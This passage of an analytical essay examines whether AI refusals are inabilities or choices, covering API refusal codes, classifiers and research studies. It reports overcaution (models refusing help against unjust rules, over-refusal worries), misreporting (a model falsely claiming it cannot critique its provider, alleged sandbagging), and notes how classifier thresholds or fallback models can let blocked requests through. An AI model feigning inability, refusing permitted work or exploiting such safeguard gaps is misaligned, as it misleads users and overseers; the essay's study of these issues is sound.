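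These points may well be right about the "I'm sorry" that often opens a chatbot's refusal, since an apology without remorse doesn't serve its purpose. But a bank's letter can turn down a loan even if its "regret" is insincere, and the landlord goes without his notice whether or not the model is sorry.

The view that the company is the one refusing is most convincing when the reply applies a rule the company has adopted. But even if the words are the company's, that doesn't establish who was unwilling. A toddler can refuse broccoli without words by clamping her mouth shut. A model might likewise decline for a reason of its own, even if its reply states only the company's position.

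The wording can still be evidence of what kind of "no" it is. Zappavigna (2025) analysed how chatbots phrase their refusals of unsafe requests in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*. They tend to start apologetically and then take a moral position, telling users what is "important" or "not appropriate". A person with a broken wrist has no need to say that carrying ladders is inappropriate. When "I can't" comes with a moral objection, it probably means "I won't", as it did for HAL. The objection may have come from training and not from any weighing of the request, but the reply still offers a justification, which would be unnecessary if the chatbot were simply unable to comply.

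### "There is none left"

Some people who refuse a request want the requester to believe that they can't grant it. Jean-Jacques Rousseau recommended something like this to tutors in Émile (1762), his book about the education of an imaginary boy. He thought that children patiently accept what the nature of things denies them but resent another person's will. He wrote that a child doesn't rebel against "There is none left" unless the child suspects that it is false.

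Rousseau therefore wanted the young child to depend on things, not people. If the child should not do something, the tutor should prevent it without forbidding it or explaining why. The tutor should refuse rarely and reluctantly, but never take a refusal back. His "no" should be a "wall of bronze" that the child tries his strength against five or six times and then leaves alone. Rousseau expected a child who always got his way to become a tyrant, and to take the first real refusal as an act of rebellion.

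This advice mixes two methods. A tutor who says no and never gives in is being honest, even if the child comes to treat the "no" like a wall. He is like the gatekeeper who can't be moved by reasons. But Rousseau also says that the child doesn't know the limits of what is possible, so the tutor can widen or narrow them as he likes. A tutor who does this by hiding the biscuits and saying there are none left is presenting his own decision as a fact about what is in the cupboard.

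A refusal disguised as an inability is easy to see through. Nine-month-old infants are already more impatient with an adult who teases them with a toy than with one who drops it. An older child who is told there are no biscuits left can look in the cupboard, and if he finds some, he has reason to doubt the next "none left" as well. A real barrier doesn't create this distrust, but it won't give way even when the child has a good reason.

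### The kidnapper who is sorry

Adults can make their choices look like facts without hiding anything. In March 1988, Nigel Lawson, the British finance minister, cut the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. One defence of such cuts is that talented people work harder when they keep more of their pay, and that this benefits the poor. In *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (1991) asks how this argument sounds when the talented rich make it themselves.

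Cohen compares it with an argument for paying a kidnapper. Children should be with their parents, this kidnapper won't return the child unless the parents pay, and so they should pay. This may be good advice from a friend of the family. The kidnapper can make the same argument, but the parents can ask him to justify the second premise because he is the one who makes it true. Cohen thinks high earners can likewise be asked why they would work less at the higher rate, though he does not think they are as bad as kidnappers.

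Top earners might answer that they would be unable to work as hard at a 60% tax rate. Cohen considers two versions of this claim. In the first, hard work requires expensive relaxation, and he replies that top earners could afford it even at that rate. In the second, they can't motivate themselves without the prospect of the extra money. He grants that feeling underpaid can slow people down somewhat independently of their will. But he attributes this to habit and to a belief that they are entitled to high pay, and the argument he is examining is meant to work without appealing to entitlement.

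Samuel Scheffler objected that some motives can't be summoned at will. A runner may need competitors to reach her best time, and money might motivate people in the same way. Cohen accepted the criticism and said that a full answer would need a psychology of egalitarian societies, which he didn't have. So he hasn't shown that the rich are unwilling rather than unable, which raises the dispute about people who "can't will" again. His explanation is still plausible for the cases he has in mind, such as finishing work at five instead of six.

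Cohen then describes a different evasion. Rich people may tell the poor that everybody has to "accept the reality of the situation", as if their own intentions were just part of that situation. Someone who says "I can't" at least admits to having intentions, and claims only that he couldn't have formed others. Cohen also noticed this evasion among British academics asking for higher pay, who said that "academics", rather than "we", would go abroad. If a kidnapper said, "Gee, I'm sorry", and then reported as a mere fact that he would not release the child without payment, we would think him crazy. People slip into talking this way more easily when they are one of millions, because each person's choice makes so little difference.

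Cohen thinks the listeners may reasonably be angry. The rich could act differently, so the poor might sensibly reject their proposal even if that left them somewhat worse off, whereas it would be irrational to resent a mountain and refuse to walk round it. Rousseau wanted to spare the child such resentment by hiding that the "no" was someone's choice. On Cohen's view, that would take away the child's chance to ask for a justification.

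### Making the excuse true

A negotiator can also avoid the lie by arranging for the "can't" to be true, or nearly so. The American economist Thomas Schelling explained how in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). A buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants the seller to believe that he won't pay more than $16,000. Any buyer could say that, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that will lose him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would have left him $3,000 better off without the bet, but now it would leave him $2,000 worse off. To convince the seller, he only has to show him the contract.

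The buyer can still pay $17,000, since he would succeed if he tried. The bet has changed his reasons but not his ability, so his "can't" is really a very firm "won't". To make it a real "can't", he would have to put the extra money out of reach, for example by locking up all but $16,000 until after the sale. The seller's request for more would then be blocked. But the buyer would have created the obstacle himself, like the Bill who arranged for something to stop him taking out his rubbish, and the seller could fairly hold him responsible for it.

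Binding oneself has drawbacks. The seller has to find out about the buyer's commitment in time, and may have made a similar one. If the seller has bound himself to take no less than $17,000 and the buyer has bound himself to pay less than that, there will be no sale, even if both would have been happy with $16,500. A person who has bound himself also can't give way when he hears a good reason to.

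Schelling mentions another method, in which the buyer sends an agent whose instructions are difficult or impossible to change. The agent can truthfully say that he has no authority to offer more. The limit is still the buyer's choice, but the seller would have to take it up with the buyer instead of the agent. An AI model whose developers have fixed its rules in advance is in a similar position, except that after training it may still be able to do what the rules forbid. In that case, "I'm not allowed to" would be more accurate than "I can't".

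### What AI companies tell their models to say

Companies have not always aimed for that accuracy. The first draft of OpenAI's Model Spec (2024) gave "I can't help with that" as an ideal reply to a user who wants tips for getting away with shoplifting. Most readers would take this as opting out in Grice's sense. But the same words would also fit a request that the model really could not fulfil, and a user who gets them in answer to a harmless question cannot tell which is meant.

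OpenAI has since revised its guidance several times. In September 2025 it changed its recommended style of refusal to "safe completion". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), this should make replies near a safety boundary more helpful and transparent. The October 2025 Model Spec says the model should say so explicitly when an instruction "cannot be fulfilled", then try to follow the rest. In context, this mainly concerns instructions beyond the model's capabilities. An August 2026 update added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

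Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, addresses disguised refusals more directly. The January 2026 version says that when Claude declines, it should do so openly, and should not deliver a watered-down result while pretending otherwise. This also rules out deliberately doing a task badly and presenting the result as the model's best. Companies that build products on Claude can restrict what it does, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere.

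Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI requires its models to give every reason for a refusal. Anthropic says Claude need not always explain why it is declining. OpenAI's rules protect some of the confidential instructions that developers write, and users may not know these instructions exist. A model can withhold its reasons and still be honest that it is refusing, just as a person can say "I won't tell you why" without deceiving anyone. But it deceives the user if it invents a technical fault to cover for a hidden instruction.

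These documents are also statements of intent. OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec that its models did not yet fully reflect it, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents it as a target. How often deployed models claim an inability they don't have must be measured.

An open refusal is more useful to the landlord if it comes with a reason. If the model says it can't write the letter, he may conclude that it is bad at legal documents and try another program. If it says it won't, he at least knows that someone or something objects. But he won't learn that proof of the earlier notice would get him his letter unless the model adds that the tenant might leave too early.

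## Where an AI service's refusals come from and what they respond to

Suppose the landlord who wants the unlawful letter types his request into an assistant on a letting agency's website. The agency's program adds standing instructions and sends everything to the developer that runs the language model. If he gets no letter, the cause may lie in the agency's software, one of the developer's filters, the model, or a tool the model tried to use. He could see the same message in each case: "Sorry, I can't help with that."

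### One request, several places to stop

Programs reach a model through an API, an interface with fixed rules about what a request may contain. The developer's server checks each request against these rules before passing it to the model. If the landlord attaches a scan in a format the service doesn't accept, the server returns an error and the model receives nothing.

Refusals can also come from filters, or classifiers. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, explains that a classifier may stop a request before the model has written anything or interrupt it partway through an answer. Anthropic tells its customers to discard any unfinished text.

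If no classifier blocks the request at the start, the model starts writing and may decline in its own words. It may also call a tool, for example to look up the tenant's notice in the agency's records. If the records are offline, the model can report the failure or carry on without them. Some search agents answer from memory when a search fails, so the landlord might get a letter with a guessed date and never learn that the lookup failed.

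The agency's program controls what the landlord sees. It can show the model's text or replace it with its own message. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* recommends writing "user-friendly messages" for classifier stops, so the landlord may be reading a sentence that an agency employee wrote months ago.

### One word for two different things

The agency's software receives more information than the landlord does, because it gets codes along with the text. Anthropic lists three kinds of refusal. When input fails a check, the service returns error 400, the standard web code for a bad request. Failed copyright checks and faulty input both produce this error, so the agency can't tell from the number alone whether it made a technical mistake or broke a rule. When a classifier stops a response, the service returns it with the stop reason "refusal". When the model itself declines, the agency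 receives ordinary text.

A program that counts Anthropic's "refusal" codes will count the classifier stops but miss the replies in which the model declined, and one that checks only for errors will miss both. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* explains that an error means the service failed to process a request, whereas every successful response includes a stop reason. A classifier stop counts as a success because the service did what its designers intended.

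OpenAI's *Chat*, a reference page for programmers, uses "refusal" in a different sense, to mean a message generated by the model. It gives "content_filter" as the code for cases where the company's filters left content out.

| What happened | Anthropic's label | OpenAI's label |
|---|---|---|
| A filter stopped the answer | Stop reason "refusal" | Finish reason "content_filter" |
| The model wrote that it would not comply | None (ordinary text) | A separate field called "refusal" |

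Programmers can request the probability the model assigned to each piece of a refusal message, just as they can for an ordinary answer. This supports OpenAI's definition, because a fixed notice inserted by a filter would have no such probabilities.

Neither company keeps strictly to its own definitions. OpenAI offers a feature that makes a model fill in a form, with fields such as the name, date and guests for a calendar entry. A refusal doesn't fit those fields, so it gets its own. OpenAI's guide to the feature says the refusal field indicates "that the model refused", but a comment in the guide's sample code attributes the refusal to "the OpenAI safety system". An older Anthropic guide says the stop reason "refusal" means that the model declined. On Amazon's cloud service, AWS, the same stop reason comes with a message that the request "was blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy".

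This looseness causes little trouble for programmers, who mainly need to know that no answer is coming. It causes more for researchers who count the codes and use the totals to draw conclusions about the model.

### What sets off a classifier

Anthropic names five categories of classifier stop: help with cyberattacks, help with biological harm, help in developing competing AI models, attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning, and other breaches of its usage policy. Sometimes the response gives no category. The category for competing models comes from Anthropic's commercial terms. A company has an obvious reason not to help its competitors, but we need not assume that the model shares it.

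Classifiers also stop things that Anthropic doesn't want to prevent. The company says harmless work in security, the life sciences or machine learning can trigger them. Its billing rules suggest roughly where it thinks this happens least. To discourage people from repeatedly probing its safeguards, it charges for some requests stopped before any output. It does so only in three categories where it measured few false alarms as of September 2026: biology, competing models and internal reasoning. It doesn't charge for early stops in the cyberattack category, or for those with no category.

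A customer can set Anthropic's service to pass a stopped request automatically to another Claude model. Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to its capability, so a weaker model may answer a question that a classifier stopped on its way to a stronger one. Whether a request is stopped depends partly on how much harm that particular model's answer could do. After a switch, the service may send the rest of the conversation straight to the substitute for about an hour. If the landlord then asks something harmless, his question may never reach the model he first wrote to, although Anthropic's guide notes that no model declined it.

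### From a glitch to a choice

People without access to the codes have to infer the cause from what they see. One user of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, reported on an online forum that it failed to summarise a magazine article about the use of AI in the war in Gaza and mentioned "blocked content". The user suspected a glitch and tried a think tank's report on the same subject, which failed too. After ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all produced summaries, the user began to suspect that Copilot's failure was a choice rather than a problem opening the files.

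The comparison was sensible, but it shows only that the article was available and that an AI system could summarise it, not that Copilot could open it. Each service fetches web pages with its own software, and a website can allow one service's software while blocking another's. Pasting the text into the chat would have tested whether access was the problem. Asking Copilot to summarise a gardening article from the same magazine would have helped show whether the subject mattered.

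Even if it did, we would still need to know whose choice it was. Copilot has relied heavily on OpenAI's models, and ChatGPT, which also uses them, summarised the article. If the two services were running similar models, the difference probably came from something Microsoft had added. The user suspected that companies were protecting themselves from legal and political trouble. That is plausible, but we can't tell from one failed task whether that was the reason or a filter was badly tuned.

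### The model that would not play

Researchers can make a similar mistake even when they have the codes. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, measured how language models deal with risk. In one game, a model could take a fixed number of tokens or a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or none. The gamble pays 10 tokens on average, so a model that prefers a sure 8 is risk-averse. The researchers varied the sure amount to find where each model switched. Claude Opus 5 switched at 9.10 tokens when playing for itself and at 7.98 when playing on behalf of a person.

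The researchers had to leave its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, out of the analysis because so many of its calls came back as refusals. The refusal rate was 100% when the model was playing for itself, for tokens that stood for nothing, 69% when it was playing for a person, and lowest when it was playing for another AI system. In more realistic stories about an AI system's own affairs, such as its computing power or reputation, 70% of calls came back as refusals, compared with 33% in those about human affairs such as farming and medicine.

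This pattern might look like scruples, a reluctance to gamble when the model's own position is at stake. In their introduction, Mikaelson and colleagues say that Opus 5.5 "shows more extreme risk aversion". They worry that leading models are becoming either rigidly neutral about risk or so averse to it that they refuse too much.

The researchers' detailed results suggest that refusals depended on the order in which the prompt described the options. One story offers the model a choice between two systems of oversight. Under the first, it may make a fixed share of its decisions without human review. Under the second, it has an even chance of making either 80% or 10% of its decisions alone. The offer was the same in both versions of the prompt, but 89% of calls returned refusals when the gamble came first, compared with 1% when the sure option did. If the researchers had reported only the average,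 about 45%, the model would have looked undecided about the offer.

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the refusals were reactions to wording. Up to a third of calls were refused even for some gambles with no story attached, and neither the size of the stakes nor the spread between the outcomes explained the pattern. On the same prompts, Opus 5 produced no refusals in 17,750 calls and Claude Sonnet 5 produced none in 18,150.

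The refusals most likely came from the filter, not the model. Mikaelson and colleagues mention that "the safety filter" returned a refusal code without a reason. In Anthropic's current documentation, that code marks a stop by a classifier, while a refusal by the model would have arrived as text. Opus 5.5 is also on Anthropic's list of models with classifiers. Opus 5 is on the list too and had no refusals, but Anthropic sets each model's safeguards separately. The older guide's looser wording leaves a little doubt.

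It is harder to say what set the filter off. According to Anthropic, prompts often trigger the category for internal reasoning by asking the model to fill in a section labelled as reasoning before it answers. At least one of the study's prompts does this, and several of the sample replies contain such a section. But a stop of that kind should come with the name of its category, and the researchers report getting no reason. The order effect is easier to understand, because classifiers typically compute a score and stop anything above a threshold. If a prompt scores close to the threshold, swapping two sentences can push it over.

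The claim about Opus 5.5's risk aversion therefore fails. A risk-averse player would take the sure amount, which every question offered. Nor does extreme caution seem to explain declining to play at all, since caution about a gamble shouldn't disappear when the gamble comes second. If a filter blocked the calls, the model made no choice that could be interpreted. Anthropic doesn't seem to have refused them either, since it has no apparent reason to prevent a game played for worthless tokens.

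The finding about Opus 5 is unaffected, because that model made choices and gave reasons for them. In one version of the oversight story, it could either be certain of making 14 of every 100 decisions alone or take the gamble, which averages 45. It chose the certain 14. It wrote that it did not value independence for its own sake and that people should extend trust gradually, based on a track record. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that such explanations may not reflect what produced the choice.

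### Rules that deserve to be broken

Researchers need replies that the model wrote to find out what its own refusals respond to. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) sent 1,290 invented requests for help in breaking rules to 18 versions of models from seven families. They included no standing instructions, so no deploying company's rules were involved. Most of the rules in the requests were plainly unjust or pointless, or came from someone with no right to make them. A typical pointless rule would require a town's residents to sort their recycling into five bins when everything goes to the same landfill. A control group contained rules that deserve to be obeyed.

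The models failed to help with 75.4% of the requests about bad rules. This figure counts deflections as refusals, including replies that offered sympathy or suggested a formal complaint without giving users what they asked for. Another model, GPT-5.4, sorted the replies, and two people who checked 200 of its decisions agreed with nearly all of them.

The title is a little too strong. The models helped with 24.6% of requests to get round bad rules and 4.2% of requests to get round good ones, so the quality of the rule made some difference. Pattison and colleagues also considered whether the models refused because the methods were dangerous, such as breaking into a computer system. A check flagged 57.4% of the bad-rule cases for such methods. The models still refused in 59.6% of the remaining cases, so danger can explain only part of the refusals.

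More surprisingly, 57.5% of replies in the bad-rule cases treated it as an open question whether the rule deserved obedience. The true share is probably lower, because GPT-5.4 found this more often than the human reviewers did. The figure also includes replies that went on to help. Among the refusals, 56.5% discussed the question, so about 43% of all the replies discussed it and then declined (0.754 × 0.565).

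We can use the same figures to check whether discussing the rule went with helping.

| The reply | Share of all replies | Of these, share that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed whether the rule deserved obedience | 57.5% | 26% |
| Did not discuss it | 42.5% | 23% |

The difference is very small. Pattison and colleagues conclude that something consistently overrides the models' ability to reason about rules. On List's account of free will, a reason has to control what an agent does, and a discussion that hardly changes the outcome does not seem to have that control.

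There are other explanations, though. A reply could count as discussing the rule even if it concluded that the rule was fine. A model might also have agreed that the rule was bad but declined because the user could get hurt. GPT-5.4 found a separate harm like this in about 70% of the unhelpful replies, although Pattison and colleagues think it found such harms too readily. The totals also combine models that behave very differently. If one family discusses rules at length and seldom helps, while another helps readily and says little, a real connection within each family could disappear from the total. A better test would use pairs of requests that differ only in whether the rule is fair.

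The families did differ widely. Versions of GPT-5.4 helped with 7.7% to 10.8% of requests to evade bad rules. Grok-4 helped with 58.0% of these, but also with 33.5% of requests to evade good rules. Pattison and colleagues call Grok-4 more permissive, not more discriminating, but that depends on the measure. The gap between its two rates was 24.5 percentage points, slightly wider than the average of about 20. However, it helped evade bad rules less than twice as often as good ones, while the models as a whole did so nearly six times as often.

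*Blind Refusal*, the researchers' post about the study in the Philosophy of Computing newsletter, describes Claude and Gemini as often considering whether the request was valid, whether to trust the user and what might follow from helping. The researchers write that ChatGPT "sandbags", which usually means performing badly on purpose. Low rates of help can't establish a purpose, because we would expect them both from a model that weighs each case very strictly and from one that reacts to any mention of breaking a rule.

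### Claims of inability

A model can also decline by claiming an inability it doesn't have. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) describes a model that seems to have done this in a single 86-turn conversation. The model analysed outside companies, institutions and fictional organisations without needing their internal documents. But when asked for similar analyses of its provider or the provider's policies, it repeatedly replied that the function was "not available" or that it couldn't judge without internal documents.

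Lee calls this "learned incapacity", after learned helplessness, in which an animal or person stops trying to escape something unpleasant after learning that nothing they do makes a difference. The name is misleading, because Lee's point is that the model still has the ability. The model resembles Paget's patients, who said "I cannot" when the trouble lay in the will, though nothing suggests that a model suffers from it. Lee doesn't claim that the model or its developer intended the pattern, and leaves open how common it is. One conversation isn't enough to tell whether the replies came from training or from the provider's standing instructions.

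Lee also offers a formula for the tendency to refuse:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(A − C))),

where A is the pressure from safety policies and similar constraints, C is the model's competence at the task, and β sets how sharply the tendency responds to the difference between them. Lee presents it as a way of describing conversations, not as a mechanism inside the model. As a description, it merges the two things we are trying to separate. If β is 1, a model with no competence under mild pressure (C = 0, A = 2) has a tendency of 0.88. So does a competent model under strong pressure (C = 3, A = 5). The first model is mostly unable and the second mostly unwilling, but the formula depends only on the difference between A and C. The comparison with other companies is more useful, because it suggests that C was high all along.

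Most classifications of refusals are limited because they sort a reply by its wording and the request. Von Recum and colleagues, for example, divided "cannot" and "should not" into 16 categories and used them to build a collection of more than seven million artificial refusals. In 2024 another group, led by Faeze Brahman, described five types of request that a model should refuse. Both schemes help developers check whether a model declines the right things, but they would probably put the excuse about internal documents under "cannot". API codes, by contrast, can show which part of the service stopped a request, but they reveal little about why a model declined in its own words.

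### Recognising harm and declining

Researchers can also look inside the models. As a language model processes a request, numbers pass through its network, and particular patterns in those numbers, called representations, correspond to particular features of the text. A model might have one representation that both marks a request as harmful and leads to a refusal, in which case recognising harm and declining would be a single step.

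Pattison and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jiachen Zhao and colleagues, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, whose title states its main finding. If that finding is right, a model could encode a request as harmless and still decline it, for instance because it contains the word "kill". A model could also decline because it encoded the request as harmful, and that refusal would more plausibly count as having a reason.

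The separation may help explain Pattison's results, since a model could represent a rule as unjust without this much affecting whether it declines. But this is still a guess, because Zhao's study concerned harm, not the legitimacy of rules. A representation of harm also shows only that the information is present. It would count as the model's reason only if it determined whether the model declined or complied.

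Pattison and colleagues also cite Bruce Lee and colleagues (2025), who induced refusals by directly altering a model's internal activity. The reason for such a refusal lies outside the model, as it does when a safety device pushes a model towards declining. This doesn't show that the reasons for ordinary refusals also lie outside the model. Similarly, a surgeon can make a patient's arm move by stimulating the brain, but that doesn't show that people never move their arms on purpose.

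### Who refuses

Whether a failure to cooperate counts as a refusal depends on which part of the service caused it. An input check that rejects a faulty file is an obstacle, and so is a broken tool. A classifier doesn't have reasons of its own in the sense that matters here, but its developer may. When the classifier stops a request for working malware, the developer has refused. The developer can refuse a request that none of its employees read because it anticipated requests of that kind, just as a shopkeeper who puts up a "No credit" sign refuses everyone who comes in hoping for credit.

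If the same classifier mistakenly stops a student's harmless question about computer viruses, the student has been blocked rather than refused, because the developer had no reason to withhold the answer. The stop becomes a refusal if she complains and the company upholds it after a review.

The refusal could also come from the letting agency. Suppose its standing instructions forbid the model to write letters to tenants, because the agency sells that service separately. The reply would look like a model-generated refusal, and in one sense it is one, since the model is applying the agency's rule. But the reason for the refusal is the agency's, and an argument about the tenant's interests won't change the answer.

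| What stopped the landlord's letter | Who refused |
|---|---|
| The server rejected his file, or the records were offline | Nobody |
| A classifier applied a rule as the developer intended | The developer |
| A classifier misread a harmless request | Nobody, unless the developer upholds the stop |
| The model followed the agency's ban on letters to tenants | The agency, through the model |
| The model declined because the tenant might be misled, and would have written a lawful letter | The model, if it can have reasons of its own |

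An organisation can exploit the confusion between these rows. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham use the term "agency laundering" for the way people obscure their responsibility by having a technology take some action and letting that technology deter others from demanding an explanation. One of their examples is the use of algorithms to evaluate schoolteachers. A teacher with a bad score may end up disputing the formula, although the officials who chose to rely on it should answer for the result.

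By this standard, the loose wording in Anthropic's older programmers' guide isn't laundering. The phrase "the model declined" may mislead researchers, but nobody seems to be using it to avoid a complaint, and the newer guides describe the classifiers openly. The letting agency would be laundering its decision if it wrote a ban itself and then told the landlord, "I'm afraid the AI won't do that." Air Canada tried something similar when it suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

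Laundering works best when the person asking can't tell which part of the service stopped the request. When a classifier stops a request, Anthropic usually gives the agency's software a category and a short explanation. The landlord sees these only if the agency decides to pass them on.

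## What follows from calling it a refusal

If the landlord's letter wasn't written because of a faulty file, he can convert the file and try again. If a classifier misread his request, he can complain or use another service. If the model declined because the tenant might be misled, he can ask it to explain, show it the earlier notice or suggest a different date. So he needs to know whether anyone refused him to decide what to do next. The answer also affects whom he can reasonably resent, whether anyone has limited his freedom, and perhaps whether he ought to stop asking.

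### Resentment and its alternatives

If someone treads on my hand, it may hurt just as much whether they were trying to help me or didn't care that I was there. The philosopher P. F. Strawson points out in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) that I will resent it much more in the second case. He calls resentment, gratitude and forgiveness "reactive attitudes" because they are reactions to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that others show us. He contrasts them with the objective attitude, in which we see a person as someone to manage, treat, train or avoid. The objective attitude can include fear or pity, but not resentment or gratitude.

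Pamela Hieronymi's book on Strawson, *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, classifies frustration and disappointment as objective attitudes. The landlord would therefore be mistaken about the cause if he resented the server, but not if he were bitterly disappointed that the agency's records were offline.

Strawson sorts the pleas that soften resentment into two groups. Pleas in the first group, such as "he didn't know" and "he was pushed", excuse one injury and leave the relationship as it was. Someone who makes a plea from the second group, such as "he's only a child" or "that's purely compulsive behaviour", invites us to take the objective attitude to the person. A neighbour's broken wrist belongs in the first group, since we can still resent her if she is rude to us tomorrow. "It's only a program" belongs in the second group and would excuse everything the program does.

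However, Strawson thinks a wholly objective attitude rules out more than resentment. We can fight, talk to and even negotiate with someone we see this way, but "you cannot reason with him". The landlord did reason with the model, in the ordinary sense, when he got his letter by proving that the tenant had already received proper notice. Yet resentment would make sense only if the model had shown him ill will or disregard, and its offer of a correctly dated letter suggests neither. Several philosophers who count such a system as an agent deny that this makes it responsible. If they are right, we can reason with it but shouldn't blame it, a combination that Strawson's contrast largely excludes.

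He does allow for a mixture of the two attitudes. Parents can't take purely one or the other toward a young child, because the child is gradually becoming someone who can deserve blame. Scolding is partly practice for when the child can. But a child remembers a scolding and grows up, whereas a model whose weights stay fixed will not learn from one user's anger after the conversation ends. Only its developers can apply the lesson to a later model, so the landlord may as well complain to them.

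### Obstacles with a will behind them

Political philosophers also care whether an obstacle comes from somebody's will. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin observed that a man isn't being coerced if he can't jump ten feet in the air, or can't read because he is blind. Coercion requires other people to interfere deliberately with something he could otherwise do.

Berlin also gives a wider test, which fits a misfiring filter better. He says a man too poor to buy bread may be unfree, depending on why he is poor. If other people's arrangements keep him poor, we may call him oppressed, even if nobody intended this. Nobody refused the student whose question about computer viruses set off a classifier, but people chose the classifier's threshold, presumably knowing that it would stop some harmless questions. On the wider test, they have restricted what she can do.

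The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit draws the line differently in *On the People's Terms* (2012). He distinguishes hindrances that only reduce what a person can do, such as illness or bad weather, from those that impose someone else's will on them by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or deceiving them about it. A roadblock subjects a driver to somebody else's decision, whereas a landslide that stops the same car does not.

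Someone who turns down a request usually does none of these things. A neighbour who won't lend her own ladder leaves the person who asked as free as before. Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) makes an exception for cases such as a pharmacist who, for no good reason, refuses to sell an urgently needed medicine. So a refusal by an AI service is more serious for people who badly need the service and have nowhere else to go than for the landlord, who can type his own letter.

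Pettit's main concern is domination, by which he means living under a power of interference that one doesn't control. A slave with a kindly master is dominated even if the master never interferes. But a drinker who gives a friend the key to the drinks cupboard and asks for it to be returned only at a day's notice is not dominated when the friend keeps it, because the friend is carrying out the drinker's own wishes. A gambler who sets an assistant to decline help with betting is not dominated either. If a company can change an assistant's rules overnight, however, people who depend on the assistant are exposed to the company's will even while the assistant grants all their requests.

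Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, proposes an explicit order of authority for the models Microsoft develops itself. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (2026), by the consultant Bas Hennis, examines the draft closely. The code comes first, followed by the policies of operators (businesses that build products on the models), and then users' preferences. When a user's request fails because of the code or an operator's policy, the failure reflects a choice by Microsoft or the operator.

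When a model has to judge a case that nobody foresaw, as the landlord's model did, it is less clear whose will the user is subject to. The decision may be the model's own. For Pettit's purposes, the company is still the one to question, because courts, regulators and customers can press it to change its rules, while a user has no comparable way to put pressure on a model.

### Objections from people who cannot consent

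So far, only the user has had something to lose. If the model could be wronged, its refusal might also give the user a reason to stop. Medical research has rules for similar cases where a person can object but can't give valid consent.

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, an international statement of ethics for medical research, requires someone else to consent for people who are too young or too ill to give informed consent. If those people are able to agree or disagree, researchers must also ask for their agreement, called assent, and should respect their dissent. Under American federal regulations, a child who merely fails to object has not assented, but a study can go ahead without the child's assent if it offers an important health benefit that the child can't get outside research.

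There are two main reasons to listen to these objections. One is respect for persons, which, under the American *Belmont Report* (1979), includes letting people choose as far as they are able. The other is welfare, because an objection is often a sign of distress, and overriding it tends to cause more. Welfare is a reason to listen even to children who are too young to understand the study. David Wendler and Seema Shah argued in 2003 that researchers should require assent only from the age of 14, but should respect the dissent of children of any age when the research won't benefit them. On this view, a child needs much less understanding for their dissent to count than for their assent to count.

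Researchers still have to decide what counts as an objection. In its 2002 guidelines, the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences distinguished the "deliberate objection" of a child too young to assent from the behaviour of an infant, who is likely to cry or pull away at almost any stimulus. The infant's crying may be a good reason to pause, but it is weak evidence about the particular procedure.

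Holly Kantin and Wendler extended the argument to animals in 2015. They hold that researchers have welfare-based reasons to consider the dissent of every animal they use, and sometimes to respect it. They also think that at least chimpanzees have a kind of agency that gives researchers a further reason. The philosopher Andrew Fenton had argued a year earlier for taking chimpanzees' dissent from harmful research seriously, and in 2011 an Institute of Medicine committee had recommended that American behavioural studies use only "acquiescent" chimpanzees. But acquiescence can be weak evidence that an animal is content with a procedure. Trainers teach monkeys to hold out an arm for an injection by rewarding them with food, so a monkey that cooperates may only want the food.

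### Letting a model leave

In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its models a way to object that goes beyond declining. According to its announcement, *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025), the models can close a chat in Anthropic's consumer apps when a user persists with abuse or harmful requests. They should do so only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed, or when the user asks them to. They should not end a chat if someone may be at imminent risk of harm.

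Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status, and presents the feature mainly as an easy precaution in case they do. Before releasing Opus 4, it tested how the model reacted to harmful requests, including requests for sexual content involving children. It reports that the model strongly preferred not to do such tasks, showed "apparent distress" with real users who sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations in simulations when it could.

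The user loses little when a model ends a chat. They can't send new messages there, but they can immediately start another chat or edit an earlier message and continue from it. A determined abuser can do the same, so the feature would give a model little protection if it needed any. In *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, a reporter for The Decoder tried to provoke a model into leaving and wrote that it "refused to hang up". More likely, the attempt hadn't met the conditions for ending a chat.

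Microsoft's Bing chatbot had also ended conversations, but for other reasons. According to Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, either an automated classifier stopped the chat or the model followed an instruction to withdraw from confrontations. Users complained that the chatbot ended chats too often.

Ensign and colleagues, one of whom worked at Anthropic, studied how often models would leave conversations if they could. They took real conversations between people and other chatbots and had three smaller models reply to each user message in turn. They gave the models a way out in one of three forms: a tool the model could call, a special word it could write, or a message after each reply asking whether it wanted to switch to another conversation. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method.

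These figures are probably too high. Models left more often when the earlier replies came from a different model, which could inflate the rates up to fourfold. Some exits were also mistakes. Of the 8,319 conversations Qwen2.5-7B chose to leave when asked, it left 1,852 (22%) because of a misreading. If a user had been asking it to rephrase sentences, for example, the model might treat the question about leaving as another sentence to rephrase. After adjusting for both problems, Ensign and colleagues estimate the real rates at 0.06% to 7%.

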